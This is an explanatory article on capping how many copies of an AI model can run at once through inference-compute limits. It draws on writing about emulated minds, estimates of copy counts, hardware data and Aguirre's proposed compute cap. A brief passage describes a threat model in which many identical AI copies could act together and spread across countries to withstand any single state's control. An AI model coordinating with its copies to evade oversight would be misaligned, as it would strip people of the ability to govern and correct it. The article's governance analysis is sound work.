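# Capping the number of running copies of an AI model through limits on inference compute

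## Running copies of AI models and the earlier idea of limiting emulated minds

A running copy, or instance, of an AI model is one stream of work by that model, with its own context, in progress at a given moment. A company that has finished a large model can run a great many copies at once on computers it already has, and can start or end any of them in moments. A cap would limit how many copies could run at once. Since every copy needs computing power, the obvious way to enforce a cap is to limit the computing power used to run models. No law seems to set such a cap so far. The idea has a precedent in older writing about emulated human minds, meaning software that reproduces a particular person's brain, where several writers asked whether society would have to control how many copies people made.

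A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model. The model takes in text as a series of tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word), calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A 300-word reply takes about 400 of these steps, and the weights do not change during inference.

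Developers can run large numbers of copies because the chips used to train a model can also run it. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that training a leading model takes a vast number of chips, which the developer can switch to inference as soon as training ends. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the number of copies those chips could then run in the "millions".

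### How one set of weights serves many copies

One loaded set of weights can serve many users at once, so a "copy" of a model need not be a duplicated file. To write a token, a chip reads the weights from its memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each weight. The reading is much slower than the arithmetic, so the chip has time to do the arithmetic for many users each time it reads the weights.

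For example, a model with 30 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes. It fits on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory that can read 3 trillion bytes a second and do 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do. Reading all the weights once takes 20 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.06 milliseconds. A chip with a single user therefore writes 50 tokens a second, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

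Reading the model's weights from memory is slow, so operators use batching, in which the chip computes the next token for many sessions each time it reads the weights. Each session still needs its own key-value cache, a record of intermediate results for every token so far, which saves the chip from reprocessing the whole text at every step. If the cache takes 200,000 bytes per token, the 20 gigabytes of memory left beside the weights can hold 100 sessions of 1,000 tokens each. With all 100 running, the chip has to read the caches as well as the weights, so a round takes about 27 milliseconds and each session gets about 37 tokens a second. The chip then produces about 3,700 tokens a second in total, compared with 50 when it serves a single user.

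But if each session holds 20,000 tokens, perhaps because users pasted in long documents, the same memory has room for only five sessions. So an inspector who knew which chip and model a company was using could still misjudge the number of copies running on the chip by a factor of twenty.

An operator starts a copy by setting aside some memory and reading in a prompt, and ends it by freeing the memory. The operator can also pause a session by moving its record to cheaper storage while the user is away, or delete the record and rebuild it later from the text, even on a different machine.

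All this makes copies hard to count. It is unclear whether a chat is still running if its user has not answered for an hour. An agent, a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, may do no inference for ten minutes while it waits for a program to finish. It may also hand parts of its job to twenty sub-agents. An operator may have the model write eight answers to one question and keep the best, so that eight streams share the record of the question and then diverge. If only streams in progress count, the idle chat is left out and the eight drafts count as eight. A company facing a legal cap would have good reason to argue for another way of counting, and it might be right.

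### Number, speed, computation and hardware

A rule could limit the number of copies running at once, the speed of each copy, their total computation, or the hardware that runs them. These limits have different effects in practice. Suppose a company's machines can generate 10,000 tokens a second with a given model and, for now, that the company can divide this output among copies however it likes.

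| Rule | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| At most 100 copies | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| At most 100 copies, each at 10 tokens per second or less | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| At most 1,000 tokens per second in total | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Half the hardware | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |

Under a plain cap of 100 copies, the company can get just as much done as before by running each copy faster. The regulator can add a speed limit, but the number of copies times their speed is total output, so the two limits together amount to a cap on computation. Tokens are not a safe unit either, since a bigger model uses more computation per token. A careful rule would count arithmetic operations (FLOP) or chips, which inspectors can physically locate. A limit on chips also has a weakness, because better software can run more copies on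 the same chips.

Operators can trade copies for speed only up to a point, though, because each token in a session depends on the one before it. In the worked example above, the lone user got 50 tokens a second, not 3,700. Operators can speed up a session by splitting the weights across several chips, so that each chip reads only its own share, but the chips must then exchange results at every step, and the gains taper off. A cap that left a company with 100 copies on 100,000 chips would certainly hurt it, but a cap at half the present number probably would not, especially since the company could also use the spare computation for a larger model or longer reasoning.

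Writers on emulation encountered the same tradeoff between speed and number of copies. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an article on the economist Robin Hanson's work, lists faster thinking and repeated copying as separate reasons why emulations might become powerful. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an emulation's speed takes close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above a human's.

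Ord makes the corresponding point for AI in a footnote. If a model needs 100 times as much inference to do a task, its developer can run 1% as many copies, or the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, the "human-days-equivalent of AI work each day" falls by the same amount. Most people who worry about copies probably have something closer to this measure in mind than a head count.

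### What the writers on emulation proposed

People worried about minds that could be copied cheaply long before there were chatbots. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that researchers learn to model small pieces of the brain, such as single cells, well enough to scan a whole brain and run it on a computer, without understanding much about how the brain thinks. He called such software an upload. It behaves like the person it came from and can do that person's job, and anyone with spare hardware can copy it.

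Hanson works through the economics using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about being copied. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. Hanson reasons that she will agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which means wages that cover some minimum standard of living. The copy does not need savings, because a lender can advance the price of its computer and body and collect repayment from its earnings. As long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, there is a case for another copy, and each new copy lowers the wage. Even if most uploads refused, a few willing ones, too many to collude on pay, would keep making copies until the wage was near the lowest that any of them would accept. There would then be more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of the same upload, but many of the original lawyers would be out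 of work.

After that, selection favors uploads who accept low pay, since they make more copies and lenders seek them out. Hanson expected growth to stop either when almost no capable upload thought copies worth making at the going wage, or when any further cut in income would damage the copies' work so much that they could not cover their costs. Because copying preserves values so faithfully, he thought selection would remove the first limit and wages would fall toward the second, somewhere near the cost of keeping a copy running. In *The Age of Em*, his later book on the same scenario, Hanson describes training one emulation for a job and copying it a million times, in a world economy that may double every few weeks.

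He expected the public to demand a cap on copies, but he thought it would be a mistake. Without a world government or strong treaties, some country would go ahead anyway, so a ban would only delay copying. Even under a world government, people could copy in secret and hide it with cryptography. Total wealth would also grow, so ordinary people who owned shares in the right firms could stop working and still get richer. If politicians had to act, he preferred a tax on uploads and copies, with the proceeds going to those who lost out. He noted the oddity that, counted per copy, this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also thought especially heavy taxes unwise, since he saw integration as the way to keep the peace with uploads. He described one private limit on copying without objecting to it, in which a family of copies might decide centrally how many of them to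 make in order to control the price of its work.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) started from Hanson's argument that emulations' wages would fall to the cost of hardware, and asked which emulations would win under that competition. Shulman's answer was "superorganisms", groups of copies whose members do not mind dying for the group. An employer could save an emulation at its freshest and most alert, start a copy from that saved state for each short job, and delete the copy afterward to free the hardware for the next one. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Members of a superorganism would accept this arrangement, while emulations that cared about their own survival would try to get out of it. With wages already at the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in output would let a superorganism's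 lineage outbid everyone else for computers.

National rules might hold this back for a time, but Shulman doubted they would last. If economies double in weeks, a country that permits self-sacrificing copies soon outweighs one that forbids them, and the second must drop its rules or submit. He cites Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which describes a future where unchecked competition has removed happiness, humour and perhaps consciousness itself. Bostrom proposed a globally coordinated policy to control that evolution, and he called an authority able to carry it out a "singleton". Neither Shulman nor Bostrom specified a number of minds.

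Shulman added that superorganisms would make such control easier. A government could staff its police with copies of one trusted saved state, as many as one for every other resident, and replace each copy after a short period of work, before its loyalties could drift. Rival powers could form joint inspection teams from copies loyal to each side. Such a force could enforce limits on reproduction, but Shulman says it could also enforce permanent totalitarianism. He describes how a cap could be enforced but does not propose one.

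The closest proposal to a cap came ten years later, from Shulman and Bostrom. They argue that if digital minds have at least as good a claim to a universal basic income as humans do, and can multiply at will, an equal payment must fall below what a human can live on. To avoid that, society must either favour humans over minds of equal moral standing or restrict reproduction. They then imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. They expect that we would change the law. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child in advance, or the state might issue permits by quota. If people could produce exact duplicates of themselves, we would also prevent elections from being decided by who could afford to create the most voters, perhaps by making the creator share one vote with all the duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue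 that any restrictions we would accept for humans with these abilities may also be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

The quota therefore appears only as part of a conditional claim. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, are more direct. They write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They also argue that a universal safety net would need rules on reproduction in the short run rather than the very long run. Because firms and states may feel nothing like parental affection for the minds they make, they argue, regulation must prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly. They add that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including private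 computers. This is the most explicit call for limits in the group, though Bostrom and Shulman say they put it forward very tentatively and do not "officially" endorse it. They do not say how many copies would be too many.

### How well the comparison holds

AI models most resemble emulated minds in their dependence on hardware. Hanson's uploads can multiply only as fast as factories make brains and bodies for them, and an AI company can run only as many copies as its chips can support. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that enforcing rules on digital minds requires governing the hardware they run on, which also applies to AI models, whether or not they are conscious.

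The analogy is weaker on the question of what a copy is. A new emulation starts with a past, plans, and in most cases a wish to go on living, so starting one is something like a birth and deleting it something like a death. Permits make sense in the emulation literature because, if lives are long, controlling births controls the population. A busy AI service starts and ends sessions all day, most of them brief, so requiring a permit for each start would be absurd. The rule would have to apply to the number of copies running at any moment, the computation they use, or the machines they run on.

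Identity is not entirely settled for emulations either. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one, and Hanson wondered which copies one should send Christmas cards to. An official with access to the hardware could still count an emulation's brain states. AI sessions are harder to count because they split, share records and vanish for an hour, so any count depends on a convention for what counts as one copy. The emulation most like an AI session is Shulman's worker, which is copied for one job and then deleted. Shulman assumed that a self-concerned emulation would have something to lose by this, but nobody has shown whether an AI session does. Bostrom and Shulman say only that it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree.

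Only some of the earlier reasons for limits depend on personhood. The arguments from voting and basic income apply only to minds that can vote or claim an income. AI sessions do neither, so these arguments do not apply to them unless the law changes a great deal. The argument from welfare might still apply if some AI systems turn out to have welfare, but even then it does not clearly support a limit on the number of copies. According to Bostrom and Shulman, two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, and the same computation at double speed contains the same experience in half the time. The amount of experience would then depend on how much computation of the relevant kind takes place, regardless of how many copies share it.

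The argument about wages carries over to AI models best, and in a simpler form. No contract lawyer has to agree to be copied, sessions have no minimum wage, and values don't need to evolve. The cost of chips and electricity sets a floor on the price of AI work, and how close the price gets to that floor depends on how hard sellers compete. But an employer choosing between a person and a model cares about the work and what it costs, so it makes no difference to the person who loses the job whether ten slow copies or one fast copy replaced them.

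### Why anyone would cap copies of an AI model

Labour competition is the oldest worry, and Ord gives its modern version. If developers reach human-level systems mainly by training bigger models, the systems may well cost much less to run than people cost to employ. Developers could immediately deploy them at a great profit, spend the profit on more chips, run more copies, and repeat the process. A ceiling on inference compute would interrupt this loop. High running costs may also interrupt it for a while, even without a legal limit. Developers now get part of their improvement from having the model do more computation on each task, and Ord estimates that every tenfold increase in this computation can raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times. The first human-level systems might then cost more than the workers they could replace, though no one knows for how long.

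Another worry is that many copies of a new model could start work on the day it is released. New human workers join the workforce one year-group at a time, whereas a developer can use its entire training cluster to run a new model. Ord calls the number of copies a key parameter for governance because it determines how much the model immediately affects the world when it is ready. In his example, if each task requires 100 times as much inference, the developer can initially use the model for only 1% as many tasks. A regulator could deliberately limit early use in the same way, with a cap that starts low and rises over some months. This seems easier to defend than a permanent cap.

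Hanson objected to delaying uploads because hardware would keep improving during the delay, making the eventual change more sudden. This objection applies with some force to a cap on running copies. If companies keep buying chips while the cap holds, lifting or breaking it would cause a larger sudden increase in copies than would have happened without a cap. A staged cap would have to rise fast enough to keep the number of copies allowed close to the number the chips could run, or be combined with a limit on the chips themselves.

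Copies of a model can also do AI research by writing code, running experiments and producing training material for the model that replaces them. Ord describes one such cycle, called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer lets a model think at great length so that it performs better than it normally would, trains a new model to give those better answers directly, and then repeats the process with the new model. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI may have made training data for its o3 model from many runs of its predecessor, o1. These runs are inference, but they take place inside the company before release, so a cap on copies that serve the public would miss them. A cap on the number of copies alone would also do little to limit their speed, which matters in research because many steps have to wait for the one before.

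The last reason is that many agents could act together, and this is where the number of agents itself matters most. People who want to conspire have to find and trust each other. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying an AI whose goals make no reference to itself produces a population with identical motives. Any flaw in the original would presumably be in every copy. A large group can also be in many places at once, which a single fast agent cannot quite match, although it can operate many accounts. Bostrom and Shulman add that such a group could spread over several countries and so withstand the local actions of any single state. A national cap would limit only the copies on hardware that the nation could reach.

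## Estimates of how many copies existing hardware can run

A regulator choosing a cap would first want to know how many copies companies can already run. AI companies rarely publish a count, so outsiders estimate it from chips, models and usage. These estimates range from about a hundred thousand to a few hundred million. Some of the variation comes from not knowing enough about the hardware, but much of it comes from counting different things.

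### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimated how many people's worth of work OpenAI could get from its model GPT-5 on tasks the model could already do. It called one person's worth of work a "digital worker".

The calculation begins with the amount of hardware, measured in H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Working from press reports, the researchers put OpenAI's total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, give or take 300,000. They estimated that 44% of this, about 480,000, was running models, while the rest trained them or ran experiments. At peak speed and 16-bit precision, 480,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10^25 operations a day. The researchers assumed less precise arithmetic, which is faster, but they also assumed that only 5 to 30% of the chips' peak speed goes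 to useful work, which brought their estimate to about 10^25 operations a day.

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 probably uses 50 to 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, generating each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so OpenAI's hardware could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

Usage figures provide a check on this estimate. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year before, and at that rate of growth it would have reached about 4 billion by September. If an average message involves 4,000 tokens and developers who build on the model add another 25%, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day, so 19 trillion is at least plausible.

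Converting tokens into workers is the least certain step. One conversion uses Epoch AI's assumption that people think at about 380 words a minute. That is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. But a token of GPT-5's output may not be worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other conversion uses the number of tokens a model needs to complete a task. In tests by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would cover the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

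Neither conversion is obviously right. GPT-5 can translate a text in far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would fill, yet on METR's tasks it uses several times more tokens than the thinking-speed figure. Epoch's researchers combined the two and estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The top of that range is about 750 times the bottom, so if a law allowed OpenAI 1 million digital workers, no one could tell whether the company had to cut its output by more than 99% or could double it.

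### Brains, workers and copies

Some other estimates divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only about 70 times smaller. Part of the gap arises because the division assumes that every brain runs day and night, while a digital worker works eight hours a day. Using eight-hour days for the brains as well raises 100,000 to about 350,000.

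The rest comes from how much computation each method allows for a day's work. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain does about 3 × 10^19 operations in eight hours. On the METR figures, GPT-5 does eight hours' worth of software work with between 8 × 10^16 and 5 × 10^18 operations. The brain method counts everything a worker's brain does, including seeing and keeping its balance, and assumes that a machine would need just as much computation. Counting tokens avoids this, but only for tasks that a model can already do. For other tasks, the brain method remains, and the brain's own speed is very uncertain.

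A digital worker is an amount of work per day, so converting digital workers into running copies, or streams in progress, requires knowing the speed of each stream. Epoch's researchers say they glossed over this detail. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is about 220 million a second. If each stream wrote 50 tokens a second, OpenAI would have had about 4.4 million copies running on average, or 11 million at 20 tokens a second. The 19 trillion probably includes text that the model reads as well as text it writes. If so, the true number of copies was lower, since a model can read a long prompt much faster than it can write one.

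These totals are all near 7 million by coincidence. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. That is the work of 18 people by the thinking-speed conversion, and of half a person to five people by the METR conversion. A company could comply with a cap on copies and break a cap on digital workers, or the reverse, just by changing how fast its service runs.

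### Amodei's millions, the AI 2027 scenario and Anthropic's agents

Amodei's figure of "millions" of copies dates from October 2024, a year before Epoch's estimate. Ord notes that Amodei also puts the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times a human's. At that speed, even one million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate. It projects the hardware for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. By late 2027, the company would be using about 15 million H100-equivalents, 6% of them to run AI researchers. Dean expected this 6% to support about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words a second. The forecast's table for the last quarter of 2027 gives lower figures of 600,000 copies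 at 430 tokens (roughly 320 words) a second.

Dean also calculated how far the company could trade copies for speed. The example uses a model with 10 trillion weights and 1,000 hypothetical specialised chips from the scenario's 2027, each able to read its memory about 200 times as fast as an H100. If the company loads the model separately on every chip and fills the remaining memory with sessions averaging 20,000 tokens, the chips run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. If it instead spreads each loaded model over ten chips and gives it only ten sessions, the chips run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is then 30 times as fast, but total output falls by more than 90% because there are only 1/440 as many copies. A severe cap on copies would therefore substantially reduce a company's total output, even if it could run the remaining copies as fast as the hardware allowed.

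The scenario's 600,000 copies, at 430 tokens a second each, would generate about 260 million tokens a second, not much more than the 220 million implied by Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's services in 2025. The key assumption is that each copy is a better researcher than any human. In the forecast, the model also shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while its abilities improve enormously. Dean warns that the later parts of the forecast, including the part on copies, depend far more on the scenario's rapid progress than the hardware projections do.

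In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed an observed count that can be compared with these estimates. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the figure as "over 30,000". That is about three times Epoch AI's very rough count of the people working at all the leading developers together in 2025.

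Anthropic also said it analysed more than a billion agent decisions during August. If all of them came from this platform, each of the 30,000 agents made a decision about every 80 seconds, which is plausible for agents that write at length between actions or wait for programs to finish. Evidently a company can count its own agents, at least on one platform and by its own definition.

The figure of 30,000 counts what was running, excluding customers' sessions and any agents on other internal platforms. Anthropic's hardware could surely have run more. Under the assumptions used above for OpenAI, 1% of its inference hardware in 2025 could have run 44,000 streams at 50 tokens a second, or fewer if the agents were working with long documents. A hardware limit would therefore have to be very tight to keep a company's internal agents to a few tens of thousands.

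### The hardware in 2026

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the computers it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a seventeenfold increase in two years. It gives similar estimates for four other developers, covering all the computing power they use for research, training and inference.

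| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five figures add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold around 20 million by then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were operating, and the leading five had about 38% of them. A cap that applied only to these five would not cover most of the rest. OpenAI's figure also leaves out the computers Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which might add a quarter to it.

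The hardware forecasts in *AI 2027* have held up well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100-equivalents to be available by the end of 2025. He expected the leading company to average 1 million over the year, about halfway between OpenAI's totals at the start and end of 2025.

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Sales have grown a little more slowly, with the computing power sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If that continues, growth in total capacity will slow toward the same rate. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s of them in the third quarter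 of 2026. That is more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier.

H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic speed, but the number of copies that hardware can run also depends on memory. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, uses an index of inference performance instead. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, with 262,000 tokens already in its cache and about 1,000 new ones to process for each request. By this index, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date rose 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold.

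Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which made up half of the peak arithmetic but almost three quarters of the inference capacity. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, has eight times the modelled inference capacity of the older H200. These capacities are calculated, and when Epoch's researchers checked them on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. They expect growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips offers a gain of about 2.2 times over the GB300.

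A cap on computing power can still let the number of copies grow. Suppose a government had frozen the world's peak computing power in mid-2025 but let companies replace old chips with new ones. If the replacements had led to the same mix of chips as a year of sales did, the number of agents the world's chips could serve would still have risen by about three quarters. A limit in operations per second is easier to write, but a limit meant to cap copies would also have to cover memory.

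Companies differ in how much of this hardware they use to run models, and for whom. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between inference for its products and research and development, with a larger share for research the year before. Half of 1.74 million H100-equivalents is about 870,000, which is 1.8 times the number used in the digital-worker estimate a few months earlier. With every other assumption unchanged, the estimate of 7 million digital workers would rise to nearly 13 million by the end of 2025, still well inside the original interval.

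Anthropic spends a smaller share of its compute budget on serving customers. Its October 2026 IPO filing reported $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year before, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of this, down from 44%, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. These are shares of spending, which may not match shares of chips exactly.

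The 66% also includes the inference that runs Anthropic's own agents, which neither the filing nor Epoch's figures report separately. Generating training data is inference as well. In Dean's breakdown for late 2027, the leading company uses 22% of its compute to generate such data and 6% to run AI researchers, compared with 13% to serve customers. A regulator who counted only inference for customers would then miss more than half of the copies' computation. Anthropic says it manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so no fixed set of machines would separate these uses.

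### How much inference each task takes

All these estimates assume that the amount of computation a copy needs to do something useful stays fixed. Ord argues that if this amount rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. But he also cites evidence that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance about as much as using three to ten times as much compute in pre-training, the main stage of training on text.

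The first version of Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) turns this into a rule of thumb: a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold increase in pre-training (10 to the power 0.7). A hundredfold increase in inference is therefore worth about 25 times as much pre-training (10 to the power 1.4). As evidence that developers could greatly increase inference, the paper cites OpenAI's o3 model, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

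The division by 100 is hard to dispute, but a developer who chooses long reasoning usually gives up fewer than 99 copies in 100, because the alternative is a larger model, which also needs more computation for every token. Ord's conclusion also depends on developers doing the extra inference after release. If they do it during training, as in the distillation cycle described earlier, each copy of the new model may need no more computation to run than a copy of the old one.

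Hardware growth also counteracts the effect. If the world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, it offsets a hundredfold increase in inference per task in about four years. At last year's growth rate for agentic inference, this would take only three years. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the computation needed for any fixed level of ability.

Tom's Hardware reports that, according to Anthropic in 2026, Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Anthropic attributes both cuts to a combination of lower prices and better efficiency, and says it preserved its margins, which suggests that its own costs also fell. These are a company's claims about its own products, and cost is only a rough guide to computation. Even if the claims are accurate, nine successive cuts of 40% would be needed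 to offset a hundredfold increase.

People are handing models larger pieces of work. Anthropic says that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. On Anthropic's scale, Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Such work presumably takes many more tokens than helping with one step at a time, though the 26% measures share of work, not computation.

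Longer tasks also bring longer contexts, which use more memory. At the 200,000 bytes per token assumed in the first section's example, the cache for a 262,000-token session would take 52 gigabytes. The chip in that example had only 20 gigabytes free, so it could not have run even one such session. No published measurement from 2026 seems to track the average computation per task over a fixed set of tasks, so it is hard to say whether the net effect has been fewer copies or more.

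Ord also suggested that the first human-level systems might cost more to run than people cost to employ, which has not been cleanly tested either. So far, selling AI work has been very profitable before the cost of developing new models. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026. The company has also signed contracts for roughly $800 billion of further computing capacity. This looks more like the loop that worried Ord, in which profits from running copies pay for more chips, than a period in which high running costs limit deployment.

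Developers can also vary the amount of inference from one task to the next. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on a simple question. So a limit that left a company with enough compute for 44,000 ordinary streams would also let it run 44 streams with 1,000 times the usual compute each. Forty-four streams would be useless for replacing a workforce, but they might be enough for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, an example Ord mentions.

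## A proposed cap of 10^20 operations per second on any AI system

In the chapter *How to not build AGI* of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed that every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems forbid them to run at more than 10^20 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). He would also forbid any output that took more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including the model's training. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the speed limit equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that limit would take about four months to do 10^27 operations.

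Developers would have to report their computation at much lower levels, starting at 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP/s. They could begin with quarterly good-faith estimates, and later they would attach a cryptographically verified figure to each output.

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. These figures seem to assume different kinds of arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, a B200 is only a little over twice as fast as an H100, so reaching the threshold would take more than 400 B200s. Aguirre recommends counting in 16-bit operations, with conversion factors for other precisions. A law would need those factors from the start.

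### What the cap is for

Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, by which he means AI that outperforms large groups of top human experts. He expects that an AI able to design its own successors would soon reach that level, and that nobody could control the result. For example, he describes a chief executive whose staff works at 100 times her speed, so that she could not keep up with the company, let alone direct it.

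He lists easy copying among AI's advantages over people, but he did not design the cap to count copies. He calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" because compute is a proxy for capability and capability is a proxy for risk. He doubts that a limit would prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit were quite low. He relies on licensing and strict liability to manage such AI. Strict liability makes developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

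The liability rules could affect ordinary companies more than the cap itself. According to the essay's *Appendixes*, a developer could escape the strictest liability by keeping its models below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps. For running a model, that threshold would be 10^19 FLOP/s or less, about 10,000 H100s. A developer could also qualify in other ways, such as building a system that does only a narrow range of tasks, but a cautious company might treat the lower number as its real limit.

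*Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2023), an earlier version of the essay, used a much lower illustrative running limit of 10^16 FLOP/s, or about ten H100s, in a revision dated September 2024. Aguirre estimated that matching human text processing takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, so this limit would have kept a system near human speed. He argued that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that runs dramatically faster than they do.

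By 2025 the proposed limit had risen ten-thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP/s. Aguirre does not derive this number where he proposes it, but it matches his estimate for OpenAI's o3 model. He calculated that o3 probably used 10^21 to 10^22 operations on each puzzle in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. A competent person solves one of these puzzles in 10 to 100 seconds, so o3 would need around 10^20 FLOP/s to match human speed on them. Under the old limit, such a system would have been thousands of times slower than a person.

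### Which computation counts

The appendixes define the terms that the limits depend on. The *compute causal graph* of a model's output is the set of digital computations whose results, if changed, could have changed that output. It includes the computation that generated the output, trained the model, and prepared its data. If some of the input came from another AI model, the graph also includes the computation behind that input, and so on back to any point where a person significantly changed the input. An earlier computation counts unless there is clear reason to believe that it could not have affected the output.

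*Output Compute* is the total number of operations in the graph, and the limit of 10^27 applies to this total. *Inference Compute Rate* is the speed at which the total grows from one output to the next. If the Output Compute is C₁ at time t₁ and C₂ at time t₂, then

rate = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The limit of 10^20 applies to this rate. Training is part of both C₁ and C₂, so it cancels out.

If a copy writes 50 tokens a second and each token takes 300 billion operations, it runs at 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. If it delegates parts of its job to 1,000 similar sub-agents and uses all their results, the rate rises to about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If the model writes eight drafts and picks one itself, all eight count, since a change in any of them might have changed the choice, but another user's unrelated conversation with the same model does not count.

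The definitions also cover some inference that a rule limited to serving customers would miss. When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the small model's total includes the computation that trained the large model. By the same logic, the operations that copies use to generate training data inside a company count toward the successor model's limit of 10^27 operations.

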